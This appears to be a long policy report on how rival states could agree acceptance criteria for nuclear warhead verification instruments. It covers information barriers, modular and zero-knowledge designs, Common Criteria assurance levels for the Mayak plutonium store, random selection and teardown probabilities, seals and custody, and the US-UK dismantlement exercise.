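The host still has to examine the inspector's program and restrict what the red side may send, because the program handles the secret data and could be written to hide some of it in the message to the black side, for instance in the choice among several valid signatures. The inspector still has to consider whether the host's chip contains a trojan that changes what the program does. Such a trojan would be harder to design if the host had to commit to its hardware before seeing the program, so that order would be worth writing into an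 agreement.

The chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) chose an FPGA because it has fewer unneeded functions than a microprocessor. They also want to use the same hardware with different sensors, so that the parties would not need new certification and authentication procedures for every instrument. The parties would then have a lasting set of acceptance tests for the hardware and a shorter set for each new program.

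The divided supply is a design concept in the 2024 paper, so it is too early to say how well it works on any object. FPGAs are also far more complicated than a 6502, and dividing the supply does not make them easier to examine.

### Modules from either party

Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, proposed a more general division. They identify the modules that matter most to one party, let that party supply them, and add a mechanism that lets the other party trust them anyway. They intend this to work even for complex, programmable modules, and think it may be a major breakthrough.

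*A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) describes a modular design in more detail. It divides radiation instruments into six kinds of module: a power supply, a detector, pulse-shaping electronics, a histogram builder that sorts the pulses into channels, a processor and an output. Each module has a simple job with defined inputs and outputs, and data flow through the chain in one direction only.

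The one-way flow is meant to block hidden switches. In an ordinary modern instrument, the processor controls the detector's electronics and receives all the data, so a rigged processor could recognise a test source and adjust the measurement. Here, the processor cannot send commands back to the earlier modules, and it receives only the sorted counts. If there are few channels, those counts also contain little information that could identify the object being measured. Engineers would have to confirm that the flow is one-way in the finished machine as well as on the diagram, because even a shared power line can carry a signal backwards.

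The parties could also take turns supplying the modules along the signal path. If the host provides the processor, for example, the inspector could provide the histogram builder before it and the output module after it. The inspector would then control everything that enters the host's processor and see everything that leaves it. The host would get the same protection around the inspector's modules.

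Some evidence suggests that a part can serve in more than one instrument. Around 2000, Sandia used the same trusted processor in TRIS, which compares items with a template, and TRADS, which measures attributes. Polack and colleagues say that this saved design costs and let the two instruments share authentication procedures. The full modular system was still a plan in 2020. Its designers had yet to find out how few channels would be enough, and the number varies widely among their target instruments. TRIS analyses 16 channels, while TRADS has 4,096 and typically uses part of that range.

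The main change to the acceptance criteria is that each test applies to a kind of module rather than a single product. Polack and colleagues want to test inputs and outputs with common laboratory equipment such as oscilloscopes, using similar procedures for every version of a module. A new detector could then replace an old one without reopening the rules for the processor. These tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. This limitation matters less for a module with one narrow job than for a complete instrument, because the module accepts fewer kinds of input, but a processor that runs a long program could still pass the test and misbehave later.

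### Measurements that don't record the secret

Another line of research tries to design measurements that never produce a secret reading, unlike the approaches above, which produce one and then protect it inside the machine. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. For warheads, the claim is usually that two objects are identical.

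Researchers at Princeton worked on a version that compares how neutrons pass through and come out of an object. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017), an article written by Sandia, explains that the host preloads an array of detectors with the complement of the expected reading. If a genuine warhead should add 300 counts at one position and 700 at another, the host could preload 700 and 300 to bring both to 1,000. A matching object therefore leaves only a flat, noisy result, whereas a false one leaves a pattern. The published test used arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, not warheads.

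Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, objects that the inspector loses control of much of the measurement because the inspector isn't allowed to see the preloaded values or touch the detectors. The Princeton scheme partly addresses this by having the host prepare several sets of detectors and the inspector choose at random which set is used with the reference item and which with the item under inspection. A host that loads the sets differently is therefore likely to get caught. The acceptance criteria would then have to cover this choice and the custody of the detectors, but would need few requirements for processors.

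In the "physical encryption" method from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead and then hits a metal foil whose make-up only the host knows. The inspector measures the radiation that the foil gives off, which depends on both the foil and the warhead, and compares the results for a reference warhead and the inspected one. Because the signal is already scrambled when it is recorded, the inspector can use ordinary electronics, but has to be sure that the host did not change the foil between the two measurements. The group tested the method on warhead stand-ins containing depleted uranium.

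Marleau's own method, CONFIDANTE, needs no preloaded secrets. A single neutron detector sits inside a rotating cylinder with a pattern of openings, and the two objects being compared stand on opposite sides of the cylinder. The pattern on one half of the cylinder is the inverse of the pattern on the other, so whenever one half lets through neutrons from part of one object, the other half blocks neutrons from the same part of the other object. If the objects are identical, the detector counts at a constant rate as the cylinder turns.

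Sandia's team tested this at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The count rate stayed constant with two plutonium dioxide hemispheres they knew to be identical, and varied when they used two different objects. This test is closer to the real task than one with a laboratory gamma source, though a plutonium dioxide hemisphere is much simpler than a warhead.

When the objects match, the raw data contain only noise around a constant rate, so the inspector could in principle run the detector and see all the data. Marleau concedes that a slight misalignment could reveal outlines. An inspector might therefore misalign the objects on purpose, and an accidental misalignment could reveal just as much. He suggests reducing the data to a single number from which nobody could reconstruct the design. That protects the host, but it means both sides must again trust a processor, although the processor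 only has to compute that number.

The detector would also record a constant rate from two empty containers. The acceptance tests would need to check that the objects emit neutrons, include a trial with objects that differ, and set limits on alignment and on how far the rate may vary. As with any template method, the parties would also need a reference warhead that both accept as genuine, and no change to the electronics removes that need.

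### Criteria that outlast the equipment

Equipment rules can go out of date quickly. Polack and colleagues say that twenty years before they wrote, the parties might have accepted a commercial detector with limited functions for sensitive measurements. Acceptance is now unlikely because most such detectors have wireless links or smartphone interfaces. A treaty from 2000 that approved commercial detectors in general would have admitted instruments that no host would want today. A rule that permitted only a short list of functions would have excluded them without being amended.

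Such a list is easier to write when the trusted part is small. A module that sorts pulses into 16 channels needs only a few lines of requirements, which still apply if engineers build it from different components. An FPGA or a modern processor needs a longer description, and some of the tests depend on the particular model. This is a reason to agree first on small parts and their connections, even if nobody yet knows which complete instrument a treaty will need. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have a similar aim in proposing to fingerprint data-centre traffic without relying on processors that both sides trust.

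Simple hardware can't make every measurement, however. Twelve energy bands were enough to distinguish cobalt from cobalt with a little caesium, but measuring plutonium's isotopic ratio requires a much finer spectrum. Parties that insist on the simplest possible hardware may therefore limit what they can verify, perhaps without noticing, before they have negotiated what they want to verify.

Marleau thinks methods have to be ready before negotiations start, because there is little time for research after that. Polack and colleagues say the same of engineering. The requirements for a module and the tests of its inputs and outputs could be ready by then. The limit that separates a match from a mismatch is harder to settle early, because it depends on how much genuine warheads of the same type differ from one another, and only their owner can measure that.

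## Acceptance criteria written as assurance levels

Buyers of computer security products can use a standard method, the Common Criteria, to write requirements before a product exists. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 1999 as ISO/IEC 15408. Governments use it to specify what a firewall or a smart card must do and how thoroughly it must be examined. In 2001 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tried to adapt the method to radiation instruments for a Russian plutonium store.

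### From threats to assurance levels

People who need a new type of device first write a protection profile. It lists the threats the device must withstand, the environment it will work in and the security requirements, but it names no product. A manufacturer responds with a security target, a similar document for a specific product. An evaluator then examines that product and its manuals, together called the "target of evaluation", and gives a pass or fail on each requirement, with a written justification.

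The requirements have to trace back to threats. Suppose the parties fear that the host will replace an instrument's program between two visits. Their objective is for the inspector to be able to detect the replacement, and one requirement might be that the instrument displays a fingerprint of its program on request. If a product fails that requirement, the parties know which threat remains. If a new threat appears later, they can trace forward from it to the requirements that need changing.

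The fingerprint is a functional requirement, because it concerns something the instrument does. Assurance requirements concern the evidence that it really does so, such as access to the source code or a second round of testing. The Common Criteria group them into seven evaluation assurance levels:

- EAL1: Evaluators test what the product does.
- EAL2: They also look at its basic structure, and the developer runs tests of its own.
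- EAL3: The developer tests more thoroughly and has to secure its premises.
- EAL4: Evaluators follow the design down to individual modules.
- EAL5: The main design documents are semiformal.
- EAL6: The developer also has to verify the design by semiformal methods.
- EAL7: The developer has to verify it by formal methods.

From EAL4 upwards, evaluators see at least part of the source code. Semiformal design documents use a restricted vocabulary to avoid ambiguity, and formal ones use mathematics. A level shows how closely evaluators examined a product, so a product with modest security claims can still reach a high level. DeVaney, Kouzes and colleagues (2001) say in *Authentication Assurance Level Application to the Inventory Sampling Measurement System* that most commercial evaluations aimed at EAL3 or EAL4.

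A national body issues a certificate for a product that passes, but this certificate is different from the host's certification of an instrument in arms control.

### Instruments for the store at Mayak

The United States paid for the Fissile Material Storage Facility at Mayak on condition that Russia would keep plutonium from dismantled weapons there securely and never put it back into weapons. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which would send the inspectors, was also paying Russia to develop two measuring instruments with information barriers. The Recording Device would check that every canister entering the store held weapons-grade plutonium. The Inventory Sampling Measurement System (ISMS) would later measure a sample of the stored canisters and also check the plutonium's mass and whether it was metal.

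The Recording Device was more vulnerable than the ISMS because Russian staff would run it every day and control everything that went into it. DTRA relied on the ISMS to check the Recording Device's results, so a rigged ISMS would have undermined both instruments.

The terms made the inspector's job difficult. *A Review of the IAEA Vulnerability Assessment Level Scheme* (DeVaney, Hansen and colleagues, December 2001) describes them. Russia would supply the instruments, run them and check them for leaks, after which US staff could no longer touch them. DTRA would still have to keep re-authenticating the equipment.

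DTRA expected to have more control over the ISMS than over the other equipment. According to the August report, its inspectors would visit for about two weeks at a time, and the ISMS would run only during those visits. Before leaving, the inspectors would tag and seal the machine and its room. DTRA would keep the units its experts had examined so it could compare later deliveries with them. Its inspectors would choose spare parts at random for use and further examination. They would also have a set of tests for the machine, although under the terms described in December, Russian staff would presumably have had to run them.

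### Five levels of authentication

The seven EALs cover only the development of a product. They give no assurance about what happens to it in use, which is a serious gap for an instrument that stays in the host's building between visits. The laboratory therefore drew up five Authentication Assurance Levels (AALs), using the same catalogue of requirements with some additions for DTRA. The December review includes a working version of what each level demands, with every level building on the one below:

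| Level | Name | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL0 | Unauthenticated | None. Nobody has assessed the equipment. |
| AAL1 | Minimally authenticated | The inspector can identify the version and has instructions for installing and using it. An independent evaluator tests its functions. |
| AAL2 | Limited authentication | The developer controls changes and tests the equipment to a written plan. Evaluators learn the basic architecture, rerun some of the developer's tests and check that the equipment resists known attacks. |
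| AAL3 | Critical authentication | Change control covers all development materials and allows only authorised changes. The developer secures its premises. Evaluators learn how the subsystems connect. The manuals make clear when the equipment is in a secure configuration. |
| AAL4 | Optimal authentication | Evaluators study the design of each module and a sample of the source code. Users can detect tampering during delivery. The equipment resists attackers with some motivation and resources. |

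The laboratory proposed AAL3 for the ISMS, although weapons plutonium might have seemed to warrant AAL4, the highest level, which was meant for assets valuable enough to justify the extra cost. DeVaney and colleagues explained in August that few people in Russia knew the Common Criteria, so it would have been difficult to explain the demands of AAL4 to the developer in time. The choice therefore depended on both the threat and what the host's engineers could learn before they built the instrument.

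The August report describes only AAL3 in detail. Most of AAL3's components match EAL4, but its search for vulnerabilities uses the component that the Common Criteria reserve for EAL6 and EAL7. AAL3 also includes EAL5's search for covert channels, which are hidden paths like the one Simmons found in digital signatures. The developer must hand over the source code of the whole system.

AAL3 requires far less in the December table, where evaluators first see source code at AAL4. The table also places automated change control, module-level design and protection against tampering during delivery at AAL4, while the August report requires all three at AAL3. Both documents were early versions, and the December table seems to follow EAL1 to EAL4 fairly closely. But the difference shows why an agreement would need to include the full text of its criteria. Two governments that had agreed only on "AAL3"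 could later have argued about whether Russia had to give the Americans all of the source code or none of it.

### The IAEA's three levels

The IAEA was planning its own scheme at the same time, also based on the Common Criteria. Its May 2001 working document defined three Vulnerability Assessment Levels (VALs). VAL1, roughly equivalent to EAL3, was for equipment that supports inspections but holds no critical information. VAL2, close to EAL4, was the preferred level for safeguards equipment. VAL3 was close to EAL5, and the IAEA intended it for small, critical and specialised devices.

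In the December review, DeVaney and colleagues described AAL3 in nearly the same words the IAEA had used for VAL3, so the laboratory wanted as its normal level one that the IAEA kept for special cases. The IAEA supplies its own evaluated instruments and worries mainly that a facility will tamper with them or feed them false inputs, whereas DTRA had to consider that the instrument itself might be false.

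The IAEA's draft contained 243 criteria for equipment developers. DeVaney and colleagues counted them by subject, not by level:

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Development and design | 77 |
| Maintaining assurance after the assessment | 52 |
| Manuals | 26 |
| Testing | 25 |
| Control of versions and changes | 24 |
| Life cycle, including development tools | 21 |
| Vulnerabilities | 12 |
| Delivery and installation | 6 |

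The IAEA took most of these criteria unchanged from the Common Criteria, revising 26 and adding two. Testing and vulnerabilities together account for 37, or about 15 per cent. The counts are a poor guide to importance, because one criterion may require an evaluator to attack a machine while another requires a label on it. The 52 criteria on maintaining assurance may have been a placeholder. The Common Criteria's developers were dissatisfied with that part and about to revise it, and DeVaney and colleagues suspected that the IAEA was waiting for the new version.

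The IAEA also wanted its assessors to report how well the equipment had withstood specified attacks, without declaring a pass or a fail. This suits an agency that decides for itself what equipment to use, but two rivals would still need a rule for turning such a report into a decision.

### Managed risk or no risk

The laboratory also encountered a disagreement about the purpose of evaluation. DeVaney and colleagues wrote that information security specialists in North America and Western Europe agree that some risks cannot be eliminated and have to be managed. In Russia, an evaluation was supposed to guarantee that the risk had been eliminated. This difference sometimes made the Common Criteria very difficult even to translate into Russian. It also threatened to delay Russia's entry into the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members accept one another's certificates, because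 all 14 members had to approve any new member.

In the August report, the laboratory took the Western view. It expected that DTRA might have to accept some residual risk, the risk left after all the checks, and it considered knowing about a compromise as important as preventing one.

A second difference affected how people wrote requirements. According to the laboratory, a Russian customer who accepted a specification was guaranteeing that it was perfect and would remain so, and nobody planned for later changes. Developer and customer therefore both had a reason to leave "lots of wiggle room" so that the finished system could still count as meeting the specification. This may be the more serious problem for criteria agreed in advance, because almost any instrument can meet a vague requirement.

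This description of the Russian side comes from an American laboratory, and some of it may have more to do with being the host than with being Russian. MacArthur and colleagues also say that the host, whichever country it is, wants total confidence in certification. A host can't recover a warhead secret once it gets out, so it would take little comfort in knowing that the risk had been managed.

Parties with different philosophies of risk can still agree that an evaluator will rerun every test, or that two copies of a program must be identical. When the evidence is statistical, they also need to agree on how much doubt is acceptable. Someone who expects a guarantee will not accept a comparison method that misses one altered circuit board in ten, or a review that covers only a sample of the code. The parties would also need a rule for flaws found after acceptance. An American evaluator expects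 such flaws as part of maintenance, while a Russian one would conclude that someone's guarantee had failed.

### What a hostile developer could pass

In a commercial evaluation, the developer usually wants a secure product but may have made mistakes, whereas at Mayak the developer came from the state under inspection. Kouzes, Cash and colleagues (2002) recognised this difference in *Authentication Assurance Levels*, which says that the arms control version must "preclude sophisticated intentional subversion attempts". The AAL3 criteria of August 2001 meet that goal very unevenly.

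Many of the criteria concern records and working practices. Each version needs a unique reference, and the developer has to list everything under change control and supply a life-cycle model with measurements of how it was applied. A host could meet all of these requirements while building a rigged instrument. The rule that only authorised changes may enter the product does not exclude a hidden switch that the host's government authorised. Guards and vetted staff at the development site stop outsiders from inserting a back door, and delivery checks reveal tampering between the developer and the user, but neither protects the inspector against a back door inserted by the developer.

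Such records still have some value, since a host that keeps a false set of design documents has to keep them consistent, and a discrepancy would give evaluators a reason to look harder. But people complained about paperwork even where nobody suspected sabotage. In *Faulty criteria*, Kash (2007) argued that the Common Criteria focused more on form than content and were too rigid to keep up with changing technology.

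Evaluators learn more about the machine from functional tests. Under AAL3, the evaluator reruns the developer's tests and adds new ones, but all of these tests can still miss a hidden switch.

The criteria most likely to catch a hidden function are those that let the evaluator study the design independently. The developer must supply source code detailed enough for someone else to build the system, and must show that each stage of the design matches the one before. The evaluator then searches separately for weaknesses and uses the findings to attack the instrument. With the complete source code, the evaluator could also rebuild the program and compare it with the installed copy, as Kouzes and Fuller recommended.

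Even here, the laboratory's plans were better suited to finding mistakes than sabotage. To save money, the evaluators might read only part of the code and assume that the rest was equally good. That assumption is reasonable for careless programming, which tends to show up throughout a program, but a hidden switch may be in only one place. If evaluators read a fifth of the modules, chosen at random, they will miss a switch in a single module four times out of five. DeVaney and colleagues wanted them to read at least the most critical parts, but a host could guess which parts those were and hide the switch elsewhere. The developer also had to identify its compilers and other tools, but the laboratory thought it unreasonable to require proof that these tools were free of faults.

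The formal AAL3 criteria do not require simplicity. The Common Criteria have a set of requirements for keeping a product's internal design simple, and the August report reproduces them but does not assign them to AAL3. Elsewhere, the report urges DTRA to make the developer limit the complexity of the code. Simplicity is the main argument for instruments like the one built on the 6502 processor, so not making it a formal requirement was a significant omission.

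The criteria on vulnerabilities also had blanks where DTRA was to specify which attacks the instrument had to resist, which types of vulnerability the evaluators should look for and how much effort they should make. Those entries would largely have decided whether an evaluation could catch a hostile state. DTRA had a reason to keep some of them secret, since they could reveal what its evaluators were able to do. But an agreement that adopted AAL3 as written would have settled the documentation requirements while letting one party decide which attacks the instrument had to resist.

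The laboratory aimed mainly to detect compromises. Preventing all of them was more than DTRA could afford, and unrealistic for equipment supplied by the host. Detection works if somebody replaces a program between visits, but not if a switch was built in from the start, because there is no later change to detect. US staff could not touch the machine after the Russian security check, so only random selection and the seals would link the evidence from their examinations to the machine in use.

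### What became of the levels

The laboratory also drafted a protection profile for the ISMS. The store went into use, and NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) puts the plutonium there at about 25 tons, in the form of pits. But little is public about the scheme after the 2002 conference paper, and it is unclear whether the ISMS ever entered service or whether anyone completed an AAL3 evaluation of it.

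Fifteen years later, Benz, Tolk and MacDougall (2017), in *Adapting the Common Criteria as a Standards-Based Approach for Authentication and Certification*, traced the levels to a joint task force of the US Departments of Energy and Defense and described new work to extend them. They considered the aims of the Common Criteria nearly identical to those of authentication and certification in arms control. They also planned to cover certification, which would have corrected an imbalance, because the AALs graded only the inspector's confidence and left the host's to a separate process. No inspection regime is known to have adopted the levels since then.

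### The Common Criteria in 2026

The commercial standard is still in regular use, and ISO (2026) published a fifth edition of its part on assurance in May. Much of the work concerns ordinary office products. Combitech's *Current certifications* lists printers at EAL2 and login software at EAL3. Evaluators examine smart cards more closely, and sec-certs' *Common Criteria* shows French identity-card software receiving certificates at EAL4 and EAL5, with extra requirements, in May 2026. The European Union's scheme has an agreed document on rating attacks against smart cards, and ENISA's *EUCC certification scheme* reports that the EU adopted a new version in December 2025. This document is close to what the AAL3 criteria left blank. It suggests that specialists can agree on attacks in advance for a narrow and familiar type of device, at least when their governments are on good terms.

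Rival governments can use the standard, but they may not be able to rely on the arrangement for recognising certificates. The Common Criteria portal's *Members of the CCRA* listed 36 countries on 24 September 2026, of which 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them. The United States was an issuer, but Russia and China were not members.

Recognition among the members is also limited. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's information security agency, recognition covers evaluations against a jointly written protection profile and otherwise mostly stops at EAL2. AAL3 would have been well above that limit. Recognition goes further among EU members, and since March 2026 the older national schemes there may no longer issue new certificates, as atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports. Britain stopped issuing certificates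 in 2019. According to the Common Criteria portal's *News and Events*, the British authorities thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security, and few developers were asking for it.

A jointly written profile is probably the most useful part for an agreement on AI, because the parties could write one for a monitoring device before it was built. But they would have to plan for repairs. In May 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned on its *Common Criteria* page of a vulnerability in a certified version of NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic, and advised users to install a later version that had no certificate. For the ISMS, any modification beyond fitting spare parts would have required complete re-authentication. Handling repairs would be harder for two rivals than for an ordinary customer, because one might suspect the other of hiding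 something in an urgent repair.

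## Testing, random selection and custody before use

In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues proposed a way for inspectors to trust an instrument that they are no longer allowed to touch, as at Mayak. The host guards the copy that will measure the warhead, and the inspectors take other copies apart instead.

Their procedure has six steps:

1. The parties design the instrument together, share the building and testing as far as possible, and each keep an identical "gold copy". Both then know the design from the inside, which helps the host look for leaks and the inspector look for hidden functions.
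2. The host certifies several copies. This answers its worry about secrets, because any of these copies is now safe to use.
3. The inspector chooses one copy at random for the visit and one or more to take home. The rest go into storage under joint seal as spares. This answers the inspector's worry that the host has rigged the copy that will be used.
4. The inspector takes its copies apart in its own laboratory, in case the instrument contains something that is not in the agreed design.
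5. The parties test the copy chosen for the visit together, at the host's site. The inspector wants to see that this particular machine works. The host wants that too, because a faulty one could make an honest host look like a cheat.
6. They measure the declared items.

The host can let some copies of the equipment leave because they have never been near a warhead. The inspector can then examine them with its own tools and with more time than it would ever have during a visit. In an earlier Los Alamos paper, *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues expect that an inspector with enough time and access could reverse-engineer a system completely, but they warn against treating random selection as a panacea. Somebody still has to examine the hardware and software, and the inspector has to know that neither the copy in use nor the copy in the laboratory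 has changed since the selection.

The parties would have to decide whether to wait for the laboratory's results before measuring anything. If they wait, the chosen copy stays in the host's building for longer. If they don't, every measurement is provisional until the laboratory finishes, and they need a rule for what happens to those measurements if the laboratory finds an alteration.

### What a random choice can catch

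Suppose that the host makes ten copies, that the inspector chooses one for use and takes three others apart, and that taking a copy apart always reveals any alteration. The calculation here is only an illustration, because the Los Alamos papers give no figures for such a case.

The host gets away with cheating only if the copy in use is altered and the three dismantled copies are all clean. If the host has altered *k* of *N* copies and the inspector dismantles *m*, the probability is

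*P* = (*k* / *N*) × C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The first part is the chance that the copy in use is an altered one. The second is the chance that the dismantled copies, drawn from the *N* − 1 that remain, all come from the *N* − *k* clean ones. For ten copies and three teardowns, the results are:

| Altered copies | Cheating succeeds | Inspector finds an altered copy | Neither |
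|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 7.1% |

The host's best choice is to alter two copies, but even then it is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. Those are poor odds for a state that wants to keep the treaty, but they may look better to one that expects no punishment. Kouzes and colleagues therefore want the inspector to work out beforehand what consequences the host would face if caught.

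In the last column, the altered copies are all among the spares, and one could go into service when the first instrument breaks down. The inspector should therefore take another copy apart whenever the parties open the store of spares.

Making more copies has limited benefit unless the inspector also dismantles more of them. With twenty copies and three teardowns, the host's best chance is still 11.7 per cent, and it would stay above about 10.5 per cent however many copies were made. Six teardowns from the same twenty copies reduce it to 6.8 per cent, but the additional dismantled instruments have to be paid for.

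This is one reason MacArthur and colleagues prefer to select modules instead of whole machines. Their example is a neutron detector built from six polyethylene slabs. Extra slabs cost less than extra detectors and are easier to carry home. They add that the modules must not be too small, because inspectors could lose track of them during selection.

### Why sampling cannot rescue a weak teardown

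The figures in the table assume that the laboratory never misses an alteration. If it sometimes does, the host can alter every copy. Random selection then makes no difference because all the copies are altered, and the host succeeds if the laboratory misses the alteration in every copy it tests.

If each teardown independently finds the alteration with probability *d*, the host escapes detection in *m* teardowns with probability (1 − *d*)^*m*. With *d* = 0.1 and three teardowns, that is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. The inspector would have to dismantle 22 copies to bring it below 10 per cent. A laboratory that found the alteration 80 per cent of the time would need three copies to bring it below 1 per cent.

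Even the 73 per cent figure is probably too favourable to the inspector, because the teardowns are unlikely to be independent. A laboratory whose microscope cannot show a change in the first copy will miss the same change in every other copy. For example, a laboratory that photographed only a chip's wiring would miss the trojans that Becker and colleagues hid beneath it, however many copies it examined. Random selection gives the inspector good reason to believe that the copies in its laboratory resemble the one in use, but this does not help if they are all rigged in a way that the laboratory cannot detect.

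The 2010 paper argues that size now matters more than complexity in authentication, because the inspector can take a small module home however complex it is. That holds only if the laboratory can then understand the module completely. Simple electronics raise *d*, which appears from the arithmetic to help more than buying extra copies.

An agreement that fixed only the number of copies and the number of teardowns would therefore omit the most important figure, *d*. The parties could estimate *d* in advance by having someone alter a few instruments and send them, mixed with clean ones, to a laboratory that doesn't know which are which. Brotz recommends blind tests of this kind between two collaborating organisations, one developing equipment and the other developing ways to inspect it. In his terms, *d* is the specificity of the examination. The estimate would cover only the kinds of alteration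 the testers thought to try.

### Comparison with a master copy

According to MacArthur and colleagues, the simplest check a laboratory can make on a dismantled instrument, and potentially a very useful one, is whether it exactly matches its documented design. The laboratory can also compare the instrument with the gold copy from the first step. But if the host built all the copies and rigged every one in the same way, the instrument would still match the gold copy, so the laboratory has to check the gold copy against the design too.

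Kouzes and colleagues suggest comparing parts with ones bought independently. For mass-market software, they suggest a "blind buy", in which the seller has no reason to suspect that the copy is for an inspection. Neither method works for parts made specially for the treaty.

Software is easier to compare. Brotz would have engineers check the compiled program thoroughly against its source code, then use it as the master copy. Inspectors can compare the installed program with the master copy directly, or compare their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the whole program. The first check is most of the work, and the parties can do it long before a visit.

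The inspectors still have to get the program out of the machine. If the instrument computes the program's fingerprint itself, a rigged instrument could display the right fingerprint while running a different program. Reading the memory chip with separate equipment would be safer, but the host may not want the inspectors' reader connected to an instrument it has already certified. Random selection can help here too. Kouzes and colleagues list memory chips among the components inspectors could select at random during operation. The host could certify a batch of identical chips, and the inspectors could choose one to install and others to read at home.

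### Testing with sources that the host controls

Testers ordinarily check a radiation detector by measuring a sample whose contents they know and the instrument's builder doesn't. Testing a warhead instrument may require samples containing several kilograms of weapons-usable plutonium or uranium. The host owns these samples, and the test takes place in the host's building.

This weakens the test in two ways. The inspector may have only the host's word for what a sample contains, so cannot be sure what the correct reading is. The host also knows which sample is in the instrument, so it could signal a rigged instrument to give correct readings until the test is over. Such a test can find an accidental fault but is much less likely to find a hidden switch.

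MacArthur and colleagues think it is possible, though not simple, to make calibration standards that the host owns and the inspector trusts. They find it hard to see how to put one into the instrument without the host knowing which one it is. Identical containers would conceal a standard's identity from the staff who carry it, but perhaps not from another detector in the same room.

Kouzes and colleagues offer partial remedies. The inspectors can use unclassified reference sources, measure them independently, keep them under seal between visits and choose among them at random on the day. The inspectors then know what result to expect, and the random choice makes it harder for the host to prepare, although the host may still see which source they have picked. Unclassified sources may also be much smaller than a warhead component, in which case the test covers only part of the instrument's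 working range.

Another option is to feed artificial signals into the electronics instead of using a source. MacArthur and colleagues describe a pulse generator that could imitate neutron or gamma signals and switch between them. Kouzes and colleagues suggest using recorded pulses from a similar system, or a mathematical model of one, which would cover more values than physical sources can. The inspector could choose the signal privately, so the host wouldn't know the answer. However, this method doesn't test the detectors, and it adds another device that both sides have to trust. A host would closely examine any device that the inspector wanted to connect inside the information barrier.

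In 2012 the Los Alamos team knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host could allow on its site. Governments could do much of this work before they have a treaty, using unclassified materials. Until someone does, negotiators can require joint functional testing in an agreement, but they cannot know how strong a test they have agreed to.

### Seals, storage and repair

The random choice protects the inspector only against alterations that the host made before it. A host that can open the chosen copy afterwards can alter it without having to guess which copy the inspector will pick. The parties therefore need a chain of custody, which NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* describes as establishing where an item came from, tracking its movements and confirming that nobody has altered it. A tag, which may be as simple as a serial number, identifies the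 item. A seal reveals whether someone has gained access to the item.

Under the Los Alamos procedure, the host has to guard the instrument from certification until the inspection, which is fairly easy in its own building. The inspector has to keep track of the chosen copy from selection until the inspection, and of the other copies until they reach its laboratory. Tracking the chosen copy is harder, because it may be a large machine deep inside a foreign country.

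A seal works better with a camera pointed at it, because an intruder then has to defeat both. Kouzes and colleagues give examples of measures that might suit different levels of confidence. For modest confidence, inspectors put passive seals, which they must examine in person, on the instrument and its reference sources. For medium confidence, they add active seals, which monitor themselves electronically, to some rooms and equipment. For higher confidence, they use active seals throughout, with video covering all the equipment and material. Kouzes and colleagues caution that these measures alone would not guarantee any level of confidence.

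Inspectors have to check seals carefully. In a joint exercise at the British weapons plant at Burghfield in 2008, American and British teams photographed tags and seals when they applied them and again when they checked them. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), which oversees American nuclear weapons work, the exercise showed that standard tools for aligning the two images are useful. If the images are not aligned, a change in camera angle could be mistaken for tampering or could hide it.

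After an instrument has been stored or repaired, the inspector needs to know whether it is still the one they examined. Kouzes and colleagues say that an instrument in occasional use may need authenticating again before each use. The parties need an agreed procedure to show that stored equipment stayed protected. If it did not, the inspector has to repeat at least some of the authentication. Re-authentication is always necessary after a repair or an upgrade.

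Repairs bring back the problem of who has the instrument last, because whoever does the work has access to its internal parts. The parties can avoid this by replacing the whole instrument or module with one of the spares under joint seal, which the host has already certified. But the host may never release a broken instrument that has measured a warhead, so the inspector may be unable to find out why it failed. A host could exploit this by reporting breakdowns until a copy that it had altered came into use. Before the first instrument is built, the parties can agree on how many spares to make, how to choose among them and how many failures to tolerate.

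### What the exercises found

Britain and the United States rehearsed much of this in 2010 and 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the Americans played Tachonia and the British played Avalonia, both fictional nuclear states. The teams negotiated which measuring and custody equipment to use and then wrote procedures for using it. The exercise ended with a visit to verify the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead.

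The warhead was a realistic mock-up with actual fissile material and simulated explosives. The teams surrounded the disassembly work with a boundary they called a "Room-within-a-Room", made up of cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors at the exits, so that nobody could remove or swap material unnoticed. The teams came from close allies and had prepared for eighteen months, but the National Nuclear Security Administration reports that the exercise still drew attention to the conflict between preserving the host's certification and preserving the inspector's authentication.

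*Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Federation of American Scientists, 2016) quotes Hauck and Russell's account of a disagreement between inspectors and hosts over authentication. The inspectors did not expect to justify their authentication tasks, or their advice on whether the parties should use a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal stake in authentication, partly because a mistake could make a compliant state fail verification. The inspectors found the hosts' questions intrusive and controlling. When the inspectors refused to answer, the hosts began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

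Keeping the inspector's methods secret helps deter a dishonest host, but an honest host needs some protection against an inspector that rejects equipment without good reason. The parties could agree in advance that the inspector may keep its methods private but must show the host the evidence before rejecting an instrument. This would not fully resolve the conflict, because the evidence could reveal the methods.

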